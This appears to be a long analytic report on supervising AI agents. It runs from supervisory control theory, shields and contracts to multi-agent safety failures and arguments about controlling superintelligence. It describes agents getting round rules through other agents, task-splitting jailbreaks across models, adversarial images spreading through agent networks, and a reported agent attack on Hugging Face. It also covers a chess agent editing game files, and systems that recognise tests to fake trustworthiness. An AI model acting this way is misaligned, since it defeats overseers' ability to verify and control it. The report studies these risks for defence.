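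Keeping cart 1 out for good is a drastic case of a general method. Every set of permitted sequences contains a largest controllable subset, though it may be empty. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, showed that finding this subset settles whether a supervisor exists. A supervisor built from the subset enforces the rule while blocking as little as possible.

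Stopping every machine would satisfy most safety rules, so engineers usually also require that the team can always finish its work. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze where the supervisor can shut every door but one. The animals must never share a room, and each must always be able to return to its starting room. In the least restrictive solution, the supervisor shuts one animal in its starting room whenever the other leaves its own.

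### Dividing the supervisor's work

A single supervisor for a large team becomes too big to compute, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of machines. Wonham and colleagues calculate that ten machines with five states each have about 10 million joint states. Engineers can instead give each rule its own small supervisor and allow an event only if every supervisor permits it. In an example from Ramadge and Wonham, three factory machines share a storage buffer and must follow rules about the buffer and the order of repairs. One supervisor for all the rules has 96 states, but four small ones together have exactly the same effect, and engineers can design each by hand.

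Separate supervisors can also conflict with each other. Suppose two one-lane corridors meet end to end. Cart 1 is in the first corridor, cart 2 is in the second, and each needs to enter the other's corridor. The supervisor of each corridor correctly refuses entry, and neither cart ever moves again. Wonham and colleagues write that such supervisors are unaware of their global interaction. A coordinator can prevent these deadlocks, but designing one generally means examining the whole team again, which takes the exponential amount of computation that the engineers wanted to avoid.

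Supervisors may also see only some events. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the classic result that, in this case, a supervisor exists if and only if the rule is controllable and observable. A rule is observable if it never requires different decisions about the same event after two histories that look the same to the supervisor. Ramadge and Wonham describe two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections, with stoplights and detectors at only some of the junctions. Their supervisor keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the last section. With a light and a detector at every junction, the second could safely follow one section behind.

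When several supervisors each see and control different events, the condition becomes co-observability. Whenever an event would break the rule, at least one supervisor that can block it must have seen enough to know. A computer can check this fairly quickly for a given rule. If the check fails, engineers have to fall back on a stricter rule that passes. There may be no single least restrictive rule of this kind, and engineers have no obvious way to find even an acceptable one. The problem remains hard even if the supervisors can communicate. According to Wonham and colleagues, the general problem with communication delays is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case. The difficulty comes from separate observations, which Bernstein and colleagues showed also make team planning much harder.

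In 2018 Wonham and colleagues reported that there were still few realistic industrial applications, mainly for lack of suitable software. But some were large. One group of engineers designed a supervisor for the patient table of a magnetic resonance scanner, a system with more than 6 billion states, and another designed one for a canal lock in the Dutch city of Tilburg.

### Shields for learned behaviour

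Engineers can list the moves of a cart that follows a fixed program, but a robot that learns by trial and error may try any move it is physically capable of, including dangerous ones. A shield supervises such a robot by blocking unsafe actions at every step, so the robot can choose only among safe ones (*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, 2020). Many shields also replace the blocked action with another.

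ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues built a shield for a team in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021). They write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this never happens", and combine it with a rough model of the surroundings that needs only enough detail to show which moves could break the rule. A program then treats the combination as a game between the shield and the surroundings, and finds every state from which the shield can keep the rule forever, whatever happens. During learning, the shield passes on any joint action that leads to such a state and replaces any that does not, changing as few robots' actions as it can. Each robot whose action it changes receives a penalty.

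Because of this calculation, a shield intervenes before a violation becomes inevitable. If a cart is heading for a wall two metres away and needs three metres to stop, it can no longer avoid a collision, so a shield would have slowed it down earlier.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated maps. Two robots had to reach separate targets, earning 100 points for arriving and losing 30 for hitting each other. After 1,000 practice runs, the researchers measured ten more, in which the robots still moved at random 5% of the time. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. A central shield monitored both robots together. In the "factored" version, several shields each monitored one block of the map, and a robot could cross a border between blocks only if the shields on both sides allowed it.

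| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps without a shield | Collisions without a shield | Steps with a central shield | Steps with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 0.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 0.3 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Both kinds of shield prevented all collisions. On three of the four maps, the robots also reached their targets sooner with a central shield than without one. Using a heavier penalty for collisions instead did not reliably prevent them when a simpler learning method controlled the robots, and on two maps those robots learned to stay away from their targets.

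The researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two robots on these maps. Factored shields worked with four agents in a different simulation. Over 20,000 practice runs, the agents collided about 207 times without shields in one layout and about 14,419 times in another. With shields, they never collided, but in the second layout they earned less reward than the unshielded agents.

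The absence of collisions was expected, since the shields' model matched the simulated world and the researchers had already proved that no collision could happen. The more informative result is that, on these small maps, a team could still learn while a shield kept correcting it.

### Two pumps and one pipe

Factored shields still need to coordinate at their borders. If each unit had its own shield and the shields could not communicate, each would have to guard against the worst the other units might do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how this reduces the team's reward in an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) gives the team the highest reward. A shield with no information about the other agent has to forbid 1, so the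 team is limited to (0, 0). But if agent 2 is committed to always choosing 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

Engineers call such promises assume-guarantee contracts. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) defines a contract as a pair $(A, G)$. The assumption $A$ describes how a component's surroundings behave, and the guarantee $G$ describes what the component ensures as long as $A$ holds.

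Suppose two pumps feed one pipe, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are their flows as percentages of the pipe's capacity. The pipe is safe if $f_1 + f_2 \le 100$. Each pump has a limit of 60. An inspector who tests each pump alone never sees the pipe carry more than 60% of its capacity, and so passes both pumps. But when both pumps run at their limits, the total flow is 120% of the pipe's capacity.

A contract exposes the mistake before anyone switches the pumps on. A pump that may run at 60 is safe only if the other stays at or below 40, so the two contracts are

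$$A_1: f_2 \le 40, \quad G_1: f_1 \le 60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_2: f_1 \le 40, \quad G_2: f_2 \le 60.$$

They don't fit together, because a guarantee of 60 does not ensure the 40 that the other pump needs. The engineer can repair them by lowering both limits to 50:

$$A_1: f_2 \le 50, \quad G_1: f_1 \le 50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_2: f_1 \le 50, \quad G_2: f_2 \le 50.$$

Each contract now guarantees what the other assumes, so the total cannot exceed $50 + 50 = 100$. Limits of 60 and 40 would also work, and would be better if the first pump draws from a cheaper source. Adalat and colleagues automate this kind of choice. Their program checks a collection of contracts in advance, and the team learns which of the safe ones earns the most reward.

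The repaired contracts still have a loophole if each pump's promise depends on the other's. If both pumps run at 60, each pump's assumption about the other is false, so neither has broken its contract, but the pipe still bursts. A valve that cannot open beyond 50 closes the loophole by making each pump's promise unconditional. Learning agents whose promises depend on one another need a more careful proof. The method in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) orders the agents and lets each rely only on promises from those before it. Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises, but they check all the promises together to ensure that the agents' permitted actions can never break any of them.

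Contracts let engineers analyse a large team without examining how each unit works inside. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) explains that a result about the whole system, derived from the contracts, holds for any components that meet them. A factory can replace a pump with another model without repeating the whole proof, as long as the new pump also stays below its limit. The engineers still have to know what limit the pipe needs.

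### Rules for language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have tried to supervise language-model agents in a similar way. An agent acts on the outside world mostly through tool calls, which are requests to run a program that, for example, sends an email or changes a database. Software can inspect each request before carrying it out. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, tool calls are controllable events, while customer replies and changes to a web page are uncontrollable.

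*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language in which organisations can write their own rules for an agent and enforce them while it runs. Other systems enforce rules about the order of events. A shop might require its agent to check a customer's identity before issuing a refund, which is the same kind of rule as "cart 1 leaves before cart 2 enters". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which translates such rules into logic and constrains the model's text so that the model cannot produce a forbidden call. The paper reports that agents obeyed the rules in 100% of cases and caused no harm on several benchmarks, while remaining at least as useful as under existing safeguards.

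The most recent proposals draw directly on the older theory. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies assume-guarantee contracts to tool calls. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) places a supervisor between an agent's reasoning and its actions, and models possible events as a Petri net, a kind of diagram engineers have long used for factories.

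Agent-C's perfect score is evidence that software can reliably enforce a rule on a language model. It is much weaker evidence that the rules cover everything that could go wrong. The developers also found that language models can write the formal rules from a policy in plain English. This saves a lot of work, but if the model translates the policy incorrectly, the software will reliably enforce the wrong rule.

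Rules about tool calls work best when each tool does one thing. "Issue refund" describes a specific action, but "run this program" could cover almost any action, and a supervisor that receives only the tool's name cannot distinguish a harmless program from a harmful one. Agents can also get around a rule through other agents. If a rule stops one agent from reading the payroll file, that agent might ask another that has access, and neither would break its own rules. As with the pumps, the engineer needs a rule for the whole team. An agent that cannot make a payment may also persuade an employee, in writing, to make it.

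### What the guarantees assume

Supervisors, shields and contracts depend on assumptions that engineers can largely justify for a fleet of carts. Each assumption is harder to justify for general models in narrow roles, and would be harder still for a system more capable than its engineers.

- The model includes every event that can happen. The corridor example already leaves one out, since it treats events as happening one at a time, and two real carts could enter at the same instant. No proof covers an event that is missing from the model.
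- The set of actions stays fixed. A cart cannot acquire a new way of moving overnight. An agent that can write and run software can give itself an action that did not exist when the engineers did the proof.
- The sensors are truthful. If a detector misses cart 1, the supervisor will let cart 2 into the corridor and they will collide, although the proof contains no error. In teams of language-model agents, the "sensors" are often logs and messages, some of which the agents write themselves.
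- The units do not plan around the supervisor. If the other assumptions held perfectly, the rule would be safe without this one, because the proofs cover every sequence in the model regardless of what motivated it. In practice the model always has some gaps. A cart with a faulty map will find one only by accident, but a unit that looks for gaps can test the limits, learn something from every refusal and try again elsewhere.

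## How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A team of AI systems can fail a safety standard that each system meets when tested alone. Researchers often put this as "safety does not compose". Similarly, two pumps can each pass inspection and still burst the pipe they share.

Teams of safe units are often safe, and testing single units is still worthwhile. But an inspector who has tested only the units doesn't yet know whether the team is safe.

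### What tests of single units can miss

A short proof in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows why a list of approved agents may not be enough. This report illustrates the proof with two secret passwords, each cut in half. Agents $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ each hold a different half of the first password, and $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_2$ each hold a different half of the second. A pair of agents is unsafe if it can put a whole password together.

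An inspector wants a list on which any $\alpha$ and any $\beta$ both appear exactly when they are safe together. The pairs $(\alpha_1, \beta_2)$ and $(\alpha_2, \beta_1)$ are safe, so all four agents must be on the list. But $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ together have the whole first password, so no such list can exist. A stricter list that leaves out $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ would be safe, but it would also exclude agents that are harmless when paired with the right partners.

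*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a similar counterexample about abilities. A forbidden ability requires two others at once, and each of two agents has only one of them, so the agents can reach the forbidden ability together but not alone. This cannot happen if each ability requires only one other at a time, because an agent with the first ability in a chain leading to the forbidden one could then reach it by itself.

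The paper concludes that checking components individually gives no formal guarantee for the system, and that better component design cannot fix this. The first claim is right about tests that cover only what each unit can do alone, but the second goes too far. Fitting both pumps with the 50% valve is better component design, and it protects the pipe because the limit allows for the other pump, as limits in any assume-guarantee contract allow for the other components. Whoever writes the standard therefore has to know what team the unit will join. The maker of a pump may know this, but the developer of a general model with thousands of business customers usually does not.

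### Which failures remain when the goal is shared

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether their operators want them to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | Example | In a team with one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Two drivers follow different rules for letting an ambulance pass | Remains |
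| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Users of a common resource exhaust it | Disappears, if the goal really is shared |
| Collusion | Usually different, in a setting meant to be competitive | Pricing programs keep petrol expensive | Remains if the shared goal is not the operator's |

A shared goal removes conflict by definition, but the units can still collude if their operator would reject that goal. Hammond and colleagues call such agents "jointly misaligned".

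Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each trained model would have done well among drivers who followed the same rules. They expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating, whereas greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

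They also list seven conditions that make failures more likely:

- some agents have information that others lack
- small changes spread through a network
- training or competition selects for bad behaviour
- agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops
- agents cannot make promises that others trust
- a group develops abilities or goals of its own
- attackers exploit the connections between agents

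Most of these do not depend on the agents' goals, so they also apply to a team with one shared goal, though trust matters less among units that want the same thing. Safe units in such a team can cause harm together if their harmless actions add up, if errors spread, or if the group has an ability or goal that no single unit has.

### Harmless actions that add up

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) in which an attacker tries to get AI models to write code with security holes. A strong model has the skill but refuses harmful requests, while a weak model without safeguards complies but can't do the difficult steps. The attacker therefore gives the difficult, innocent-looking steps to the strong model and the simple, harmful ones to the weak model. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, but Claude 3 Opus and the weaker Llama 2 70B together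 succeeded 43% of the time.

In that experiment, a person divided the task to get around the safeguards. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that a team can have the same effect when it divides up ordinary work. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model, on 12 tasks where the most profitable solution was unethical.

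Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs based on real enforcement cases. One was to plan how a regional bank could raise its profits, as the lender Countrywide Financial had once done through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were software projects. In the first, agents built a news recommender from data in which false stories attracted more views. In the second, they built a system to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

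With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. A language model scored the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 against a rubric based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average, partly because they refused some jobs outright, which earned them full marks. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also scored single agents higher, giving them an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for teams.

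The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when a manager agent divided the work, it often passed on the technical task without the ethical limits. An agent asked only for financial projections seldom considered who might be harmed, while a single agent saw the whole job. Second, some agents in the consulting teams raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had built a fairly balanced ranking system approved a colleague's script that maximised misinformation.

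Teams scored lower than single agents on ethics, but the gap was much smaller with a newer model. The table shows the size of the gap, with ethics scored from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

In consulting and sepsis treatment, the newer teams improved but lost most of their business advantage. In news recommendations, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more ethical by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change.

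Shen and colleagues found a similarly large gap with Claude Sonnet 4 but no general gap with two OpenAI models. The OpenAI result is less reassuring than it seems, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. Single agents did better than teams in only some scenarios when scored against a rubric based on OpenAI's published rules. A team can be less ethical than its members would be alone, but how much less depends heavily on the model and the task.

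### Errors that spread

Suppose 50 units work in a chain, and each does its part without a mistake 99% of the time. If nobody corrects mistakes, the final result is free of them only $0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$ of the time, so the team falls far short of the 99% standard that every unit meets.

Hammond and colleagues measured something similar with 100 news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote the articles in different styles, such as one for teenagers, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. It answered about 96% correctly at first and less than 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking a single rewrite might well accept. Newer models would probably lose less per rewrite, but a longer chain of rewrites could cancel out the improvement.

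Attackers can also introduce an error deliberately. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Gu and colleagues (2024) on a manipulated image that makes an agent disobey its developers and pass the image on in routine exchanges. In networks of up to a million agents, the number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, for instance, one image reaches a million agents in 20 steps.

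### Does the order of the agents matter more than the model?

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies how an early judgement spreads through a team. "Topology" means which agents see which others' output, and in what order. The rest of the title denies that safety and fairness depend on how large or how well aligned the model is, which is a much stronger claim than that they depend on topology.

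The researchers created 5,760 loan applications covering every combination of values for a few characteristics, such as credit score, income, age and visa status. Four agents assessed each application as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. All four ran on the same model and kept the same instructions. In the sequential version, each agent saw the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last agent made the decision. The researchers changed only the order of the four roles, which has 24 possibilities.

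| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

The order made a large difference. With the smallest model, many applicants would have received a loan under one order and been turned down under another, even though their files were the same. Teams tended to approve more loans when the data scientist or the consumer advocate went first and fewer when the risk manager did.

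With the large models, the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an error. The later agents must often have been following the first, because the outcome depended on the order of the agents. Agreement alone would not show this, since copies of one model may reach the same view independently. The small model's results are harder to interpret, because its agents disagreed more often and changing the order also changed which role had the final say.

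In a parallel version, the four agents worked independently and a fifth acted as judge. The judge running on the smallest model approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. This system would have scored very well on a test for equal treatment of ethnic groups, because it approved nearly everybody. The judge running on Llama 70B still distinguished between applicants, approving about 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high ones.

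These results suggest that scale matters. The gap between the best and worst orders shrank from 59 percentage points with the smallest model to about 21 with the two large ones, and the larger judge did not approve almost everyone. The full results in the appendix show that sensitivity to order falls with scale, although Bajaj and colleagues write that it grows. (The appendix covers three models, while the main text lists four.) The agents' readiness to agree did grow with scale.

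The experiment provides even less evidence about alignment, because the researchers never varied how aligned the agents were. They also published no results for a single agent, so readers can't tell whether the teams did worse than one agent would have. An approval rate doesn't measure safety directly, though it is troubling that the rate depends on who speaks first.

Shen and colleagues found almost the opposite. They tried 90 team designs of different sizes and structures. The design made little difference to the ethics gap, but replacing the model nearly closed it on two of three kinds of task. Operators have good reason to consider which model a team runs on, as well as to test the team in several arrangements.

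### Abilities and goals that only the group has

Emergent agency means abilities or goals that belong to a group but to none of its members. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a termite colony, which can build a mound that no single termite could. They worry that three narrow programs, one each for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making new chemicals, could together design dangerous compounds far beyond the ability of any one of them.

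Goals are harder to identify than abilities. Hammond and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour. By that test, a group of moderation programs on a social network might have the goal of shifting users' political views, even if each program only filters posts or tries to hold users' attention.

In February 2025, they knew of no clearly dangerous case among advanced agents. A possible case has appeared since. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on the software company Hugging Face, according to "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

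A group can also reach a judgement that most of its members reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit study a voting puzzle of this kind in their work on group agency. Suppose three agents are deciding whether to release a software update. All three accept that an update may go out only if it has been both tested and authorised.

| | Tested? | Authorised? | So release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
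| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The team releases the update if the agents vote on the two questions and then apply the rule, but not if they vote directly on the release. Under the first procedure, the team acts on a conclusion that two of its three members think is wrong. An engineer who asked each agent separately whether to release the update would have predicted the wrong outcome.

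### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) hypothesize that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not AGIs individually. They define AGI as a system that can do any task humans routinely do.

They illustrate the idea with a financial report. Agent A receives the request and divides the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, and agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. In their example, no single agent could have produced the report.

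The argument for the hypothesis is partly economic. The best general models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents, and common technical standards let these agents find and hire one another. Human experts might also sell narrow services to the network while AI systems set the objectives.

The other part of the argument, that single models have uneven skills, has held up less well. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. But METR (May 2026) estimated in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" that the tasks an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time take a person 16 hours or more. If single models keep improving this fast, one of them may become general before any network does. The argument from cost would still apply after that.

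A patchwork AGI might emerge without anyone noticing, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. They also suggest looking for "intelligence cores", small groups of agents that come to interact often and steadily with one another.

Their defence has four layers:

- Market design sets the rules under which agents trade. Agents work in a sandbox with controlled access to the outside world, and each has an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, an agent deposits money that it loses if it acts maliciously or negligently. Fees discourage agents from cluttering shared databases, and automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trade when activity rises suspiciously fast.
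- Baseline agent safety is the condition of entry. Each agent must resist manipulation, have a reliable off switch and be aligned on its own.
- Monitoring and oversight deal with failures that the designers did not foresee. Trained people can investigate and intervene, and some alarm thresholds stay secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.
- Regulation covers legal liability, insurance, international coordination and limits on how much computing power any one group can accumulate.

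Tomašev and colleagues draw on company law to address liability, since it can hold a firm responsible as a single entity even when no individual employee is to blame.

### Are visible interactions easier to govern?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI. Overseers could regulate the communication between agents, which a single AGI doesn't have, instead of having to align one opaque mind. For example, they could prevent an agent that runs code from directly contacting one that holds private data.

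This advantage is real but easy to overstate, because overseers can see the figures that agent D sends to agent A without knowing why D chose them. If the units are language models, the messages between them are visible but each model is still opaque inside. Even the messages may mislead, since units can also communicate through their actions, as Witsenhausen's first robot did by moving a pallet. The case that a network can be governed is therefore stronger when its units are narrow programs that engineers understand.

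The volume of messages also makes oversight difficult. If 1,000 agents each send 100 messages an hour, and a person needs one minute to check a message, checking them all would take nearly 1,700 people. Tomašev and colleagues want people to review only consequential actions and software to monitor the rest, but they concede that a capable system might flood or manipulate its reviewers.

They also concede that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive. If buyers cannot tell a careful agent from a careless one, they will choose the cheaper one, and careful agents will lose business. Safety certificates could help if buyers would pay extra for a certified agent, but someone would have to estimate the risks of complex work in advance, which is often impossible. A single operator has an easier task because it can require the checks in every unit of its team, though it too will be tempted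 to save money.

There would also be no clear moment at which a network becomes an AGI. A developer can test a single new model before releasing it, but a network may gain abilities gradually, with no release to delay. Tomašev and colleagues accept this and suggest monitoring trends as well as thresholds. Overseers could then see that the danger is growing, but they would still have to decide when to act, probably while the network is earning its owners a lot of money.

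The four layers could also fail together. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous event in ten. If the misses are independent, one event in 10,000 gets past all four, but if the same weakness affects every layer, as many as one in ten will. Tomašev and colleagues rely on the layers failing for largely different reasons, but they also expect that many agents may be copies of one model. Hammond and colleagues warn that such agents share flaws, and automated monitors built on the same model might share them too.

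The whole defence also depends on somebody building the market and persuading agents' owners to use it. An operator who assembles a team can do this from the start. This is much less likely to happen in a network that grows by itself across many companies, which is the case that worries Tomašev and colleagues most.

### When a team of narrow units stops being narrow

A team is narrow if its units together can do only one task or a small family of tasks. A larger team is not necessarily broader. A warehouse fleet that learns to pack and label parcels as well as carry shelves is still narrow, because it only ships goods.

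Doing something that no member could do alone is not enough either, since two robots that lift a heavy rack together do that. Tomašev and colleagues also require the network to manage such tasks across many fields. Their example of a financial report does not show this, because it is only one kind of work, and experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that this kind is unusually easy to divide.

Most of the breadth in the example comes from agent A. If A were a simple program that always called B, C and D in the same order, the team would produce only financial reports. If A is a general language model, it can interpret an unfamiliar request, work out the steps and look for agents to carry them out. With enough specialists available, the team could do many things, even though A's official role is only to coordinate. This is why Tomašev and colleagues think a better orchestrator could suddenly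 turn an ordinary network into a general one. They believe this could also happen without an orchestrator, if agents can find and buy each other's skills directly.

For the purposes of control, a team is no longer narrow once its operators cannot list in advance what it might do. The supervisors that keep carts apart depend on such a list. The list stays short when the team's members, tools and sequence of work are fixed, but not when the team can recruit new specialists or write its own tools, even if every specialist is narrow. Operators can check for this before any dangerous ability appears by finding out who or what can add a unit, a tool or a new kind of task.

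## The argument that controlling superintelligence is a different problem

Some researchers argue that the operators of a superintelligence could not list in advance what it might do, and would lose several other advantages at the same time, so that experience with weaker systems would hardly help. Their argument has four premises:

1. Overseers cannot reliably judge work that is far beyond their own ability.
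2. The system understands that people oversee it, and takes their measures into account when it acts.
3. The system finds options that nobody listed.
4. Some failures are irreversible, so operators have to succeed on the first try that really matters.

If all four are true, success in controlling weak systems is little evidence that the same methods will control strong ones.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* already contains much of this. He warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case at length in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the central difficulty as a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals, and "after", when it would succeed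 if it tried.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim in the book's title, because a reader can agree that controlling superintelligence is a different problem and still expect people to solve it. To show that everyone will probably die, one also has to argue that developers will fail to make AI care about human survival and that no breakthrough will come in time. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* lists both as separate premises.

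### Superhuman work and the chess engine

Yudkowsky argues that people cannot check all the possibilities a smarter system considers, or foresee what its plans will lead to. He compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century complete drawings of an air conditioner. That person still would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew at the time.

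He also claims that an AI whose actions people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than humans in that field. This is too strong when results are easy to check. Nobody can find the two prime factors of a large number by hand, but a computer can instantly multiply them to confirm the answer. The claim is more plausible for an economic reform or a new drug, because checking them requires predicting how the world will respond. Researchers have begun to test how well weak overseers can judge stronger systems.

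A chess engine satisfies this premise and is still easy to control. Even a grandmaster often can't tell why Stockfish rates one move above another. But the operator doesn't need to know, because the engine can only choose a legal move, and no legal move affects anything outside the game. The engine also has no information about its operator, and its goal doesn't extend beyond the game.

If a general agent that plays chess badly is told to beat Stockfish and has access to the computer running the game, it might edit the file that records the position or replace Stockfish with a weaker program. The agent is much worse than Stockfish at chess but much harder to control, because its abilities are broad and it has a goal that it can pursue by means other than chess.

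Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he accepts that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe. He expects people to lose in complicated fields that they understand poorly, above all the human mind. But narrow systems can also be harmful. A chess engine is safe partly because nothing outside the game depends on its moves. A program that could only design viruses would be about as narrow and would need no lasting goals, yet people could do enormous damage with its designs.

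### Systems that take their overseers into account

Engineers can trust a cart's test results because the cart behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Yudkowsky argues that a system aware of its situation can choose its outputs to mislead people, including about how capable it is. People may then learn very little from even a long record of good behaviour.

Suppose an operator thinks a new system is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. A trustworthy system passes every test, and an untrustworthy one that cannot recognise tests has a 50% chance of passing each one. The untrustworthy system would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests in a row, so ten passes raise the chance that the system is trustworthy from 50% to 99.9%.

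Now suppose that an untrustworthy system recognises 95% of tests, behaves well whenever it does, and passes half of the rest. It passes each test with probability $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.975$, and all ten with probability $0.975^{10} \approx 0.78$. After ten passes, the chance that the system is trustworthy is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.78} \approx 56\%,$$

so the operator has learned almost nothing. Ten thousand such tests would still be informative, but not if the system recognised every one.

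A system can understand its overseers without deceiving them. A good assistant, for example, predicts what an employer will check in order to get it right. This understanding is alarming only if the system has a reason to work against its overseers. Bostrom offers such a reason in his "instrumental convergence" thesis, that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. People who might switch the system off are an obstacle to many of these goals.

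According to *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a system counts as having goals if it steers towards outcomes at all. It doesn't need a model of itself or a single fixed aim, and the goal may come from several systems interacting. So a team could in principle work around its overseers even if no system in it would do so alone.

Bostrom's thesis shows that power would be useful for many purposes, but not that training will produce a system that seeks power against its operators' wishes. A system that cared enough about those wishes would not seek power against them, however well it understood its overseers.

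### Options nobody listed

The third premise contradicts the most important assumption of supervisory control, that the model includes every event that can happen. Yudkowsky writes that a powerful AI will search among options that people do not consider. In his usual example, which is extreme, an AI with internet access pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to do the laboratory work for microscopic machines that later kill everyone at once.

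The premise doesn't depend on this scenario, because much weaker systems already do things their operators did not plan for. For example, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during what the technology newsletter Platformer describes as internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were general models that OpenAI had given a narrow role.

Operators usually respond to such an event by adding the missing option to their list. That would be less useful with a superintelligence, because its options might depend on facts that nobody else knows, like the physics of the air conditioner. Operators could then think carefully for years without completing the list.

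Yudkowsky also doubts that developers can keep a powerful system's abilities narrow. He points out that any method of driving red cars also works for blue ones. This is a good argument about language models, because a model that can find security holes to repair them can also find them to exploit them. It is much weaker for narrow systems in general, since nothing Stockfish does to choose a chess move would help it drive a car.

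### The first critical try

Yudkowsky considers the fourth premise the source of nearly all the danger. He expects that with unlimited retries, people would work out how to control a superintelligence within a hundred years, and the solution might be simple. For decades, most neural networks processed signals with a complicated function called the sigmoid, until researchers found that the much simpler $\max(x, 0)$ worked better. Those researchers had decades to experiment, and their failures didn't kill anyone.

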